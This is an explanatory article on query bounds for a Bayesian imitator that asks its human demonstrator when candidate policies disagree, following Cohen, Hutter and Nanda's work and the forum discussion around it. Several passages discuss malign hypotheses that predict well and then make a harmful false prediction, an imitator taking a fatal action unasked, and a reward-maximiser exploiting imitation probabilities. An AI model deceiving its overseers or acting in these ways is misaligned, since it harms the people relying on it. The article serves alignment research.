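# How many questions a Bayesian imitator must ask: query bounds and the prior weight of the human's policy

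## An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the imitator, learns to act by copying a person who already acts well, the demonstrator. Usually engineers record the demonstrator, fit a model to the recordings and then let the model act alone. But an imitator's actions change the situations it meets next. One odd reply to a client can start a conversation unlike any in the recordings, and the training data are then of little use.

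*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) studies an imitator whose training never ends. At every step, the imitator either acts by itself or makes a query, letting the demonstrator choose the action and learning from that choice. Earlier formal work had assumed that the world restarts, which undoes the imitator's mistakes. The paper drops that assumption, so mistakes can be permanent. The imitator therefore needs a rule for when to query, and the rule is useful only if queries become rare. The number of queries it makes before then depends on how much probability it gave the demonstrator's true policy before seeing any data.

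### Policies and their weights

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history, which is the record of all actions and observations so far. A policy for a complaints desk might give a refund with probability 0.9 to a first-time complainer and 0.2 to a customer who has complained five times this month. A policy can therefore describe a demonstrator who is partly random or who grows stricter over the years.

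The imitator starts with a finite or countably infinite list of candidate policies. Each candidate has a positive prior weight, which is the probability, before any data, that it is the demonstrator's true policy. These weights sum to one. When the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that action, then rescales the weights to sum to one again. By Bayes' law, the results are the posterior weights. If one candidate gave the observed action probability 0.9 and another gave it 0.3, the first candidate's weight triples relative to the second's.

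All this assumes that the true policy is on the list, an assumption known as realizability. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, defines realizability more generally as the prior giving at least some probability to the process that generates the data, and lists what can go wrong without it. Even without realizability, a Bayesian predictor's total loss exceeds that of any candidate by at most the logarithm of one over that candidate's prior weight. But the posterior can oscillate forever, and the probabilities need not be calibrated. This is a serious problem for an imitator that uses its posterior to decide when to ask. Cohen and colleagues assume realizability throughout, but they concede that it is infeasible in many contexts because a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person.

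One of the survey's difficulties does not apply to an imitator. An agent that models the whole world also has to model itself, and it cannot hold a full model of itself. An imitator models only the demonstrator, and *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that announced the work of Cohen and colleagues, points out that the imitator can be bigger than the person it models. The list of candidate models can also be very broad. One of the paper's examples includes every program that computes a policy in linear time and weights each in proportion to 2^-length, so each extra bit of program halves the weight.

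### Prior weight and description length

On a long list any single weight is tiny, so it is easier to count in bits. If w is the prior weight of the true policy, its description length is K = log2(1/w), so w = 2^-K. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, make this conversion for any set of weights and call the choice between the two scales mostly a matter of notation.

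The word "description" comes from coding. Peter Grünwald explains in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* that every probability distribution has a matching code in which an item of probability p has a codeword of about log2(1/p) bits, and that every code in which no codeword is the beginning of another has a matching distribution. So K is the number of yes-or-no answers that single out the true policy under the code that matches the prior. In the simplest case, a uniform prior over M candidates, each candidate has weight 1/M and takes log2 M bits to describe.

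| Description length K | Prior weight w | Size of a uniform list with this weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 0.001 | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 0.000001 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | about 0.000000001 | 1,073,741,824 |

Ten more bits divide the weight w by about a thousand. The size of the list matters much less when a bound depends only on its logarithm. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) recall a standard result for learning from independent samples, in which the number of samples needed grows with the description length of the target. Making a class of predictors a million times larger adds only about 20 to the term that measures its size in a bound of that type, but the same enlargement of a uniform list multiplies a bound that grows with 1/w by a million.

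A designer also cannot make K small for everybody. At most 2^k candidates can have a description length of k bits or less, because their weights must not sum to more than one. A prior that gives one person's policy ten bits has room for at most 1,023 others that are as short. K therefore depends on both the person and the prior, and Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and short under another. For priors built from program length, this makes the choice of programming language matter, and Cohen and colleagues see no clear criterion for choosing one.

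### The lowest probability that any plausible candidate gives

At each step the imitator ranks the candidates by posterior weight. It puts a candidate in the top set if the candidate's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it, where α is the threshold. The nth candidate is no heavier than any above it, so it holds at most 1/n of that combined weight. It can therefore be in the top set only if n is at most 1/α, so the top set never has more than 1/α members.

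For each action the imitator then looks up the lowest probability that any member of the top set gives it, and takes the action with that probability. These minima usually add up to less than one. What is left over is the query probability θ:

θ = 1 − (sum, over all actions, of the lowest probability in the top set)

Take a complaints desk with two actions, pay and refuse, and three candidates:

| Candidate | Posterior weight | Pay | Refuse |
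|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Lowest value | | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With α = 0.05, all three candidates are in the top set, since even C's weight of 0.10 exceeds 0.05 times the total of 1.00. The imitator pays without asking with probability 0.3 and refuses without asking with probability 0.1, so it asks with probability θ = 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6. An ordinary Bayesian predictor would average the three candidates, assign a probability of 0.81 to paying, and never ask.

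With only two actions, θ is the gap between the candidates' highest and lowest probabilities of paying, here 0.9 − 0.3. The imitator therefore asks only when the candidates disagree, not merely because the demonstrator acts at random. If all three candidates gave both actions a probability of 0.5, the minima would add up to one and the imitator would choose between the actions with equal probability, as the demonstrator does.

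C has a tenth of the weight but causes most of the asking. If α is raised to 0.15, C drops out, the minima become 0.8 and 0.1, and θ falls from 0.6 to 0.1. The choice of threshold is delicate because a candidate counts either fully or not at all. If C is the true policy, the imitator with the higher threshold pays on its own with probability 0.8, where the demonstrator would pay with probability 0.3. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the true policy, which the programmers must estimate. For K = 30, that could mean an α of about 10^-12 and a top set of up to a trillion candidates.

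As long as the true policy is in the top set, the lowest probability that set gives an action cannot exceed the true one. The probability that the imitator takes an action itself is therefore never higher than the probability that the demonstrator would take it in the same situation, and it is zero for anything the demonstrator would never do. Queries add to the total, because the demonstrator may also choose that action when asked. Suppose A is the true policy. Then the desk refuses with probability 0.1 through the imitator and 0.6 × 0.1 through the demonstrator, which makes 0.16 in all, compared with 0.10 if the demonstrator handled every request. In general, the probability of an action can rise by a factor of at most 1 + θ, which approaches one as queries become rarer.

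In their forum post, Cohen and colleagues worry most about a malign hypothesis, a candidate that predicts the demonstrator well until it makes a harmful false prediction. Its good predictions give it a high posterior weight, and nothing in the record shows beforehand that it is malign. But when it departs from the true policy, the true policy gives the harmful action a probability near zero, so the minimum is also near zero and θ jumps. Even if the imitator has not queried for a very long time, it can still query at that moment.

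### Why only queries teach the imitator anything

The posterior weights change only at steps where the demonstrator chose the action. Suppose the imitator at the complaints desk queries the demonstrator, who pays. The weights of A, B and C become 0.67, 0.30 and 0.04. C is now below the threshold of 0.05, and θ will be 0.1 if the same situation comes up again. If the demonstrator refuses instead, the weights become 0.32, 0.32 and 0.37. C then ranks first, and θ would still be 0.6 the next time the situation came up.

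Now suppose the imitator pays without making a query. The weights stay at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The imitator's own calculation produced the payment, so it holds no information about the demonstrator, and counting it as evidence would mean using the imitator's guesses to confirm themselves. The customer's reaction isn't evidence about the demonstrator either, because it comes from the environment, and the candidates differ only in what they predict the demonstrator will do. The weights therefore don't change between queries, but θ still can, because the candidates may agree more or less in each new situation than in the last.

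Queries are therefore the imitator's only source of data, but each one takes the demonstrator's time. Cohen and colleagues remark that an imitator with θ = 1 at every step would match the demonstrator perfectly, because the demonstrator would choose every action. Such an imitator would be as safe as the demonstrator but would save no work. An imitator that never queried would learn nothing beyond its prior. The guarantee that the imitator resembles the demonstrator therefore needs to be paired with a guarantee that querying fades. The paper's first theorem provides this by bounding the expected sum of the cubed query probabilities in terms of 1/w.

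### K or 2^K

If the true policy has a prior weight of 2^-K, a limit "tied to the prior weight" could mean about K queries or almost 2^K. If every query halves the weight of the wrong candidates, about K queries bring the true policy's weight up to the same order as that of all its rivals combined. If the list instead holds 2^K equally weighted candidates and every query eliminates just one, removing the wrong ones takes almost 2^K queries.

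Both kinds of dependence occur in the theory of prediction. A predictor that averages over all the candidates has a total expected squared error of at most ln(1/w), about 0.69 times K. Poland and Hutter proved that a predictor that relies on the single best candidate at each step can do exponentially worse, even when the candidates are just coins with different biases. The imitator is somewhere between these two predictors, since it consults many candidates but any one of them can force a query. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that one usually tries for a logarithmic dependence on the probability of the correct demonstrator, and that this did not seem possible here.

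For K = 10, the two totals are 10 and 1,024 queries. At one query a minute, these would take ten minutes and about seventeen hours of the demonstrator's time. For K = 20, the totals are 20 and about a million. For K = 30, which is surely too few bits for a person's policy, they are 30 and about a billion, which would take half an hour and about two thousand years at the same rate.

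## Proofs that limit the imitator's queries

Cohen and colleagues proved a limit that is much larger than K or 2^K. If the programmers choose the threshold α as the paper recommends, the limit grows as 2^(4K), so each extra bit in the description of the demonstrator's policy multiplies it by 16. The limit applies to the sum of the cubed query probabilities, which can stay finite while the number of queries grows without bound.

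### A limit on the sum of cubes

Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues limits the expected sum of the cubes of θ over the imitator's whole life, which has no end:

E[θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + …] ≤ s, where s = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

Here |A| is the number of available actions, w is the prior weight of the true policy, and α is the threshold for entry to the top set. The expected value averages over the randomness in the demonstrator's choices, the environment's reactions and the imitator's own draws. The theorem assumes realizability but nothing about the environment.

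An infinite sum of positive terms has a finite total only if the terms shrink towards zero, so θ tends to zero with probability one. After some point, therefore, no step has a high query probability. A step with θ of at least 0.5 adds at least 0.125 to the sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most 8 × s. For steps with θ of at least 0.1, the same reasoning gives at most 1,000 × s.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem allows infinitely many queries. This is possible because cubing a small query probability makes it much smaller. Suppose θ is 1/√n at the nth step. The cubes never add up to more than about 2.6, so the theorem is satisfied for any s above that. But the probabilities themselves add up to about 2,000 over the first million steps and about 20,000 over the first hundred million, and their sum grows without limit. This imitator asks less and less often but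 never stops.

The theorem also does not determine when the queries occur. Poland and Hutter make the same point about sums of squared prediction errors, noting that a finite sum does not imply a rate at which the terms shrink, because they need not fall steadily.

The bound is simpler if every candidate is deterministic, meaning that it gives one action probability one in each situation. Then θ is zero when the candidates in the top set agree on an action, because the lowest probability for that action is one, and θ is one when they disagree, because every action has a lowest probability of zero. Zero and one equal their own cubes, so s limits the expected number of queries itself. A limit on the cubes differs from a limit on the queries only when candidates are partly random, as models of a person surely have to be.

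### The expected number of queries in t steps

Even with random candidates, Theorem 1 limits the number of queries over any fixed stretch of time. The expected number of queries in t steps is the expected sum of the t query probabilities. The cube of an average is never larger than the average of the cubes, so:

(average θ over t steps)³ ≤ average of θ³ over t steps ≤ s/t

Taking the cube root and multiplying by t gives:

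expected queries in t steps ≤ t × (s/t)^(1/3) = t^(2/3) × s^(1/3)

The paper's outline of a later proof gives the growth as t², apparently by mistake. The full derivation gives t^(2/3), and a sum of t probabilities cannot exceed t.

The limit is lower than t, the number of queries an imitator would make by asking at every step, only when t exceeds s, so its practical value depends on the size of s. The limit is a tenth of all steps after 1,000s steps, and a hundredth after 1,000,000s steps. Theorem 1 alone cannot give a better limit, because an imitator with θ equal to (s/t)^(1/3) at each of t steps would reach the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes and make exactly t^(2/3) × s^(1/3) queries on average.

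### Why the threshold has to be below the prior weight

Raising the threshold α tenfold makes s a thousand times smaller, but a high threshold can exclude the true policy from the top set. The imitator then loses its protection against actions that the demonstrator would never take. Theorem 2 limits this risk by showing that the true policy stays in the top set at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w.

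The proof tracks the inverse of the true policy's posterior weight, which starts at 1/w, changes only at queries, and never rises on average. In the complaints desk example, if A is the true policy and has a weight of 0.60, the inverse is 1.67. If the imitator queries, the demonstrator pays with probability 0.9, which raises A's weight to 0.67 and lowers the inverse to 1.5. The demonstrator refuses with probability 0.1, which lowers A's weight to 0.32 and raises the inverse to 3.17. The average inverse after the query is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 3.17, which is still 1.67.

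The inverse weight therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who plays only fair or losing games and never goes into debt. Such a gambler has at most a one in a hundred chance of ever multiplying the starting sum by a hundred. The true policy can drop out of the top set only if its posterior weight falls to α or below, because the weights being compared sum to at most one. That requires the inverse to grow from 1/w to 1/α, a factor of w/α, which has probability at most α/w.

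If α equals w or exceeds it, 1 − α/w is zero or negative and the theorem guarantees nothing. With α = w/100 the true policy stays in the top set with a probability of at least 99%. Putting this value into the formula for s gives:

s = |A| × 1,000,000 × (24/w⁴ + 12/w³)

The limit now grows with the fourth power of 1/w, because Theorem 1 already had one factor of 1/w and the threshold adds three more. Lowering α from w/100 to w/1000 cuts the risk of losing the true policy from 1% to 0.1%, but makes s a thousand times larger. For two actions and α = w/100, the numbers are as follows.

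| Description length K | Threshold α | Most candidates the top set can hold | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10^-5 | about 100,000 | about 5 × 10^19 |
| 20 | about 10^-8 | about 100 million | about 6 × 10^31 |
| 30 | about 10^-11 | about 100 billion | about 6 × 10^43 |
| 1,000,000,000 | about 10^-(301 million) | about 10^(301 million) | about 10^(1.2 billion) |

At one step a second, even the imitator in the first row, with K = 10, would need about 1.7 trillion years before the limit on its queries fell below one query per step. A billion bits, or 125 megabytes, is a reasonable size for a model of a person, and the value of s in the billion-bit row has more than a billion digits.

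Koen Holtman, who commented on the forum post that announced the paper, gave an example of what happens when the threshold α is too high. The list has 10^10 candidates of equal weight, all of which agree with the demonstrator's record so far. At some moment, every candidate except the true policy predicts an action that kills the demonstrator. With α = 10^-4, the top set has room for only 10^4 candidates, and ties are broken arbitrarily, so the true policy has about one chance in a million of being included. Almost certainly, then, the whole top set agrees on the fatal action, θ is zero, and the imitator takes that action without asking. Theorem 2 gives no useful guarantee here because α/w is a million.

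Holtman then considered what happens in the example after the demonstrator is killed. The surviving candidates begin to disagree, so the imitator queries the demonstrator, who is dead and does nothing. Each time, this inaction raises the weight of the candidates that predict it. Eventually the imitator also does nothing, and its behaviour matches the demonstrator's perfectly. Convergence to the demonstrator's behaviour therefore gives little assurance of safety if the true policy is missing from the top set at a critical moment.

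With α = 10^-11, the top set can hold all 10^10 candidates, including the true policy, which gives the fatal action a probability of zero. θ therefore rises to one, and the demonstrator acts instead. Holtman accepted that the method works in this case, at least for a finite list that contains the true policy. But lowering α from 10^-4 to 10^-11 raises s from about 5 × 10^23 to about 5 × 10^44 for two actions. If the candidates are deterministic and differ only at that one moment, the imitator needs only one query, because the demonstrator's answer rules out every wrong candidate.

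### Averaging over candidates or trusting the best one

Much of the gap between one query and 10^44 comes from how the proof treats predictors that use only some of the candidates. A predictor that averages over all the candidates has a much smaller limit, ln(1/w).

Consider a Bayesian predictor that watches the demonstrator take every action. The probability it gives to a whole record is the weighted sum of the probabilities that the candidates give to it. One of these candidates is the true policy, with weight w. So the predictor gives the record at least w times its true probability. The probability of a record is also the product of the probabilities of its steps. If one divides the true probability by the predictor's at every step and multiplies all the ratios together, the intermediate terms cancel and the product is at most 1/w. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

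sum over all steps of ln(true probability / predicted probability) ≤ ln(1/w)

This holds for a record of any length. Each term's expected value is the relative entropy between the true and predicted probabilities, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. Relative entropy is at least the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities, so the total expected squared error is at most ln(1/w). Poland and Hutter credit this result to Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of universal prediction. The limit is 6.9 for K = 10, 13.9 for K = 20, and 693 million for K = 1 billion. It also limits how often the predictor can be badly wrong. For K = 20, the expected number of steps at which it misjudges a given action's probability by more than 0.1 is at most about 1,400.

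If the predictor uses only the candidate with the highest posterior weight, the cancelling argument fails, because the best candidate can depend on the next action. Suppose there are two candidates with a weight of 0.5 each, one certain that the demonstrator will pay and the other certain that she will refuse. The best weighted probability before the first action is 0.5. It is still 0.5 after a payment, from the first candidate, and 0.5 after a refusal, from the second. Dividing each later value by the earlier one would give both actions a probability of one. The predictor has to rescale these to 0.5 each, and because of this rescaling the logarithmic limit no longer holds.

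Poland and Hutter add up the excess probability over all possible records and find that it is at most one. The truth can make a particular record up to 1/w times as likely as the best weighted probability suggests, so if such records keep occurring, the expected error from this excess can reach 1/w. Their limit on the total squared error is then 1/w + ln(1/w). For a predictor that first selects the best candidate and then uses only that candidate's prediction, the limit is 21/w. They consider this second method omnipresent in machine learning, where engineers usually fit one model and use only that. Neither limit can be improved by more than a constant factor without further assumptions, because Poland and Hutter found lists of candidates on which the error is of order 1/w.

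For K = 20, the limit is about 14 for the predictor that averages and about a million for the one that trusts the best candidate. The imitator's s is about 6 × 10^31, though it limits a sum of cubes and so isn't strictly comparable. Cohen and colleagues place their result closer to those for single-best predictors than to those for averaging predictors. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen conceded that the bound he could prove grows faster than the inverse of the prior weight as that weight shrinks.

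*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to give up averaging. Relative entropy depends on which of the two distributions comes first, and the logarithmic limit covers only the relative entropy from the demonstrator to the imitator. Suppose the demonstrator never insults a customer and a Bayesian imitator gives insults a probability of 0.01. The relative entropy from the demonstrator to the imitator is only about 0.01, because everything the demonstrator does has a probability of 0.99 or more under the imitator. In the other direction it is infinite, because the imitator sometimes does something the demonstrator never does.

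In new situations, an open-minded Bayesian imitator has to give some probability to many actions that the demonstrator would never take, because it doesn't know enough to rule them out. The 2024 paper shows that a program trained to maximise a reward, and penalised for straying from such an imitator, can exploit these probabilities. The paper suggests the querying imitator as a replacement in theory, but describes it as intractable, like full Bayesian imitation, and says that nobody yet has the tools to test it in practice.

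### From mixtures to single candidates to queries

The proof of Theorem 1 extends Poland and Hutter's argument from the best candidate to the n best. Cohen and colleagues first suppose that the demonstrator takes every action and the program only watches. They average the predictions of the n best candidates, each in proportion to its posterior weight, and show that the total expected squared error of this mixture is at most 6/w + 3.

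The proof compares the mixture with a version that picks the n best candidates afresh after each possible next action. This version's probabilities can add up to more than one, as they can with a single best candidate. Over the whole run, its total distance from the ordinary mixture is at most 1/w, and so is its total distance from a copy rescaled to add up to one. The rescaled copy's total relative entropy from the truth is at most 1/w + ln(1/w). Combining these bounds gives the limit of 6/w + 3 for the ordinary mixture.

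A mixture can be accurate while one of its members is badly wrong, and the imitator depends on every member of the top set. So the next step recovers a member's prediction from two mixtures, one with that member and one without it. At the complaints desk, the mixture of A and B gives paying a probability of 0.867, and the mixture of A, B and C gives it 0.81. Adding C lowered the probability by 0.057. Since C has a tenth of the weight, its prediction must be ten times as far below 0.867, at 0.3 after rounding, which is its actual prediction. For the same reason, the error in C's recovered prediction can be about ten times as large as the errors in the mixtures.

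Each member of the top set holds at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and the candidates ranked above it. Its error can therefore be up to about 1/α times the errors in the mixtures, and its squared error up to about 1/α² times the squared errors. Cohen and colleagues use this to show that a single member's total squared error is at most (24/w + 12)/α². The top set can have up to 1/α members, and its members change over time, so they add up the limits for all 1/α places in the ranking, which gives (24/w + 12)/α³.

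The lowest probability that the top set gives each action comes from one of its members, so the same total covers the errors of these lowest probabilities. The probability they leave over, θ, equals the sum over the actions of the true probability minus the lowest one. The square of a sum of |A| terms is at most |A| times the sum of their squares. So if the program watched every step, the expected sum of θ² would be at most s = |A| × (24/w + 12)/α³.

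But the imitator learns only from queries, so only steps with a query count towards the total. A step has a query with probability θ, so its expected contribution is θ × θ² = θ³ instead of θ². If θ is 0.1, a step with a query adds 0.01 to the total, but only one step in ten has a query. The average is therefore 0.001 a step, and the total takes ten times as many steps to reach the same limit. An imitator that asks rarely also learns slowly, and its candidates can continue to differ slightly for a very long time.

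Several of these steps seem to make the bound looser than necessary. The limit of 6/w + 3 is the same for every n, so it does not tighten as the mixture broadens, even though a mixture of all the candidates is the full Bayesian predictor, whose error is at most ln(1/w). The proof also counts the maximum error for each of the 1/α mixtures, but does not show that they can all reach it in a single run.

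However, more careful accounting at this step alone, allowing for members of the top set with shares well above α, would reduce the factor of 1/α³ only to about a third of its size. If the weights are equal, the nth candidate has a share of 1/n, so the squared errors of the first, second and third candidates can grow by factors of 1, 4 and 9, and so on up to 1/α². These factors add up to about a third of 1/α³.

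For deterministic candidates with equal weights, simple counting gives a much tighter bound than the theorem. As long as α is below w, every candidate that agrees with the record is in the top set. The imitator queries only when two of these disagree, and the demonstrator's answer then eliminates at least one of them. With 1,024 candidates it can therefore make at most 1,023 queries, while s is about 5 × 10^19. The counting argument fails for random candidates, because one action rarely rules out a candidate that gave it a small but positive probability. In the paper's simulation, which used random candidates, the imitator still needed only a few hundred queries.

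### What the queries buy

The remaining theorems show that an imitator that rarely queries also acts much like the demonstrator, provided the true policy stays in the top set. Theorem 3 adds up, at each step, the gaps between the probabilities with which the imitator takes actions itself and the probabilities with which the demonstrator would take them. This total is at most θ, so the expected sum of its cubes over all steps is at most s/(1 − α/w). Theorems 4 and 5 also assume that the environment and the demonstrator react to an action in the same way whoever took it. Theorem 4 bounds the relative entropy from the imitator's t-step histories to the demonstrator's by about s^(1/3) × t^(2/3), which becomes negligible per step as t grows. This is the direction of relative entropy that the Bayesian limit does not cover. Theorem 5 shows that if a bad event has a tiny probability p when the demonstrator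 acts the whole time, its probability under the imitator is also small and goes to zero as p does.

The paper emphasizes Theorem 5 most, because it needs no ceiling on how bad the event might be. Its proof uses the fact that the imitator raises the probability of any action by a factor of at most 1 + θ. But the limit is weak because s is large. For K = 10, two actions, α = w/100 and only 1,000 steps, p would have to be below about 10^-(163 million) for the theorem to put the event's probability under one. A cruder argument gives a better limit here. Since θ never exceeds one, each step can at most double the probability of a history, and 1,000 doublings come to about 10^301. That is still a poor guarantee, but it covers any event with p well below 10^-301. Theorem 5 gives a better limit than the doubling argument only when t exceeds about 3s, which is far more steps than most users would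 run.

### Tighter limits for tasks that restart

Cohen and colleagues call their route to the bound circuitous and its dependence on 1/w disappointing. They do not know whether extra assumptions would give a better rate, or whether they missed a stronger result that needs none. They argue informally that a period of uninterrupted demonstration at the start would usually raise the weight of the true policy. In the 2021 announcement, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, they had already said that the bounds could probably become much tighter and asked readers for help. No tighter version of Theorem 1 seems to have appeared by October 2026. The 2024 paper by Cohen and colleagues reuses the earlier guarantees for its own proposal.

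Much smaller limits exist for tasks that come in episodes, where the world restarts after a fixed number of steps. Cohen and colleagues cite two of these. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire needed on the order of T³/ε demonstrated actions for episodes of T steps and an error rate of ε. Kshitij Judah and three co-authors reduced this to the order of T × log(T³/ε) by letting the imitator choose when to ask. For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, the number falls from a hundred million to fewer than two thousand.

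Recent work on episodes also has query bounds that depend logarithmically on the size of the list, which the imitator's bound does not. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help* (2026) gives a bound that grows with the logarithm of the covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every function in a class to a chosen accuracy. But the bound also grows with the cube of the episode length H. An imitator whose world never restarts has one episode of unlimited length, so the formula gives no limit on its queries.

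*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) has the same difficulty, and it is easier to see there. Its proof counts as many as H queries for every round in which the imitator asks anything, which makes sense only if rounds end. *Learning from First Discrepancies with Joint Reset and Pilot Guarantees* (2026) discusses a related method by Li and Zhang. Like Holtman's example, this method assumes a finite list of policies that contains the true one. But it draws a policy at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end, so it also relies on having another episode.

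Restarts help because they let a learner make mistakes repeatedly with little harm. A learner that may fail in one episode out of a hundred can ignore a candidate that goes wrong once in ten thousand, whereas the imitator must keep considering that candidate while its weight stays above the threshold. This difference doesn't explain the whole fourth power of 1/w. For some lists of candidates, any cautious imitator must make about 1/w queries, so at least one factor of 1/w must remain in the worst case. Cohen and colleagues left open whether the other three are necessary.

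## Worst cases in which the imitator must keep asking

With the threshold α at a hundredth of w, the upper bound on the imitator's queries grows as 1/w⁴. No published list of candidates seems to force that many. Known constructions force about 1/w queries from any learner that is never allowed to make a mistake, and the imitator's rule for choosing the top set can raise this to about 1/w². Lists that contain only deterministic candidates are the easiest to analyse, because a query then rules out wrong candidates permanently and one can count them.

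### At most one query for each wrong candidate

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies learners that face a choice similar to the imitator's. An opponent picks a rule from a known list and then presents situations one at a time. For each, the learner either predicts what the rule prescribes or says "I don't know", and it sees the correct answer only when it doesn't predict. The run fails if any prediction is wrong. Because the opponent can choose any situations, the results still hold when a learner's actions influence which situations it meets next, as an imitator's do.

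In a simple method for a finite list of N candidates, the learner outputs "I don't know" whenever the candidates that still fit the record disagree. The correct answer then rules out at least one of them, so this happens at most N − 1 times.

Li and his co-authors illustrate this with a bar whose owner wants to predict fights. A fight breaks out whenever one regular, the instigator, is there without another, the peacemaker. Ten regulars can form 1,024 groups, so an owner who memorised the outcome for each group might have to admit ignorance 1,024 times. But there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so an owner who lists the possible assignments and crosses off those ruled out by what happens has to admit ignorance at most 89 times.

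With equally weighted deterministic candidates and α below w, the imitator has the same ceiling of 1/w − 1 queries. It can make far fewer, because one query eliminates every candidate that predicted the wrong action at that step. In Holtman's example, one query was enough for a list of 10^10 candidates. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen noted that a single wrong candidate with n times the weight of the true policy still takes only one query to rule out, rather than n.

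### Candidates that disagree one at a time

Christiano's first comment in that discussion described a list of candidates that forces the imitator to make a query for almost every wrong one. N candidates face N decisions, any of which could end in catastrophe. At each decision, a different candidate disagrees with all the others. One of the candidates is the true policy, so at one unknown decision it alone disagrees, and all the false candidates agree on the same catastrophic action.

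With N = 4, the candidates at a complaints desk might look like this:

| Decision | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refuse | pay | pay | pay |
| 2 | pay | refuse | pay | pay |
| 3 | pay | pay | refuse | pay |
| 4 | pay | pay | pay | refuse |

Suppose G is the true policy. At the first decision, E disagrees with all the other candidates, and the imitator can't tell whether E is the true policy. It asks, and the demonstrator pays, which rules out E. The second query rules out F in the same way. At the third decision, only G and H are left and they disagree, so the imitator asks again. The demonstrator refuses, which rules out H. Only G remains, so the imitator doesn't need to ask at the fourth decision.

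Christiano concluded that the imitator must query at all N decisions, since every day and every hypothesis looked alike. Cohen replied that they are not quite alike, because earlier answers have ruled out some candidates, but he accepted that the number of queries grows as 1/w. The exact count depends on which candidate is true. If it is E, the imitator needs one query, which rules out the other three candidates. If it is F, it needs two queries, and if it is G or H, three. The average is 2.25. For N = 1,024, the maximum is 1,023, which equals the upper bound from Li and his co-authors, and the average is about 512.

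A learner that always went with the majority would never ask, and it would make one mistake in N decisions, which is excellent by the usual standards of machine learning. Christiano's list requires many queries only if the learner must avoid even that one mistake.

Poland and Hutter published a similar list in 2005. The true sequence consists only of ones, and each of the N − 1 false candidates predicts ones up to a different point and zeros from then on. At each step, one more false candidate switches to zeros and is refuted. A predictor that relies on the best candidate assigns zero and one a probability of 0.5 each for N − 1 steps, because each symbol is always predicted by some candidate of equal weight. For N = 1,024, its total squared error is 511.5. A predictor that averages over the same candidates has a total error below 1.3, because one differing prediction among hundreds barely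 changes the average. The imitator would make 1,023 queries on this list.

### Ordinary rules that are as hard to learn

Li and his co-authors give an ordinary class of rules with the same property as these lists. Suppose a complaints desk has a checklist of 40 possible conditions, such as a receipt or an undamaged box, and the demonstrator pays only if a claim meets every condition she insists on. She may insist on any selection of the 40, so there are 2^40 possible rules, or about 1.1 trillion. A learner that guesses "refuse" whenever it is unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, but one that is not allowed to guess can need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of conditions.

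Claims that meet exactly 20 of the 40 conditions show why. There are about 138 billion of them, and for each there is a rule that requires exactly those 20 conditions, so it pays that claim and refuses all the others. If the demonstrator actually insists on all 40 conditions, she refuses every one of these claims, but each refusal rules out only one of the 20-condition rules. A learner that must be certain therefore has to ask about 138 billion times, which is about an eighth of the number of rules. The guessing learner gets all of these claims right without asking.

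In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, Hanneke and Yang (2014) generalized this pattern into a measure called the star number. It is the largest number of situations for which a list of rules contains a central rule and, for each situation, a rival that differs from the central rule there and in none of the others. If the desk pays for every claim above some unknown amount, the star number is two, because a rule that differs from the central one on some amount also differs on every amount between that one and the central rule's cutoff. If the desk pays for amounts between two unknown limits, the star number is infinite, because for any finite set of amounts, the central rule can pay for none of them while each rival pays for exactly one.

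Unlike the imitator, Hanneke and Yang's learners can choose what to ask about from a large pool of situations and may keep a small error rate ε. Even so, when answers contain no noise, the number of questions they need in the worst case is at least on the order of the star number or 1/ε, whichever is smaller. If the star number is finite, a number of questions proportional to log(1/ε) is enough. If it is infinite, halving the tolerated error rate roughly doubles the minimum. For an imitator that tolerates no errors, 1/ε therefore no longer limits the minimum. Hanneke and Yang also report that most of the interesting classes in learning theory seem to have an infinite star number, including straight-line boundaries in two or more dimensions.

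Excluding very narrow exceptions makes the star number finite. If the amounts run from 0 to 1 and the desk's two limits are at least 0.1 apart, the star number lies between 20 and 22. If the limits can be as close as 0.001, it lies between 2,000 and 2,002. The worst-case number of questions depends on the narrowest exception in the list of candidates, and a list of all programs includes exceptions that last a single step.

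### How the threshold adds a second factor of 1/w

So far the candidates have had equal weights. With unequal weights, the imitator can make many more than 1/w queries, because candidates with much less weight than the true policy can enter the top set. The following calculation, which is not from the literature, applies the top-set rule of Cohen and colleagues to deterministic candidates with any weights, and assumes that α is below w.

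The true policy is always in the top set, since the demonstrator's answers never count against it. A lighter candidate can join it only if its weight is at least α times a total that includes the true policy's weight w, so its prior weight must be at least αw. Because the prior weights sum to one, fewer than 1/(αw) candidates are heavy enough. Each query removes at least one of them, so the imitator makes fewer than 1/(αw) queries. When α = w/100, this bound is 100/w².

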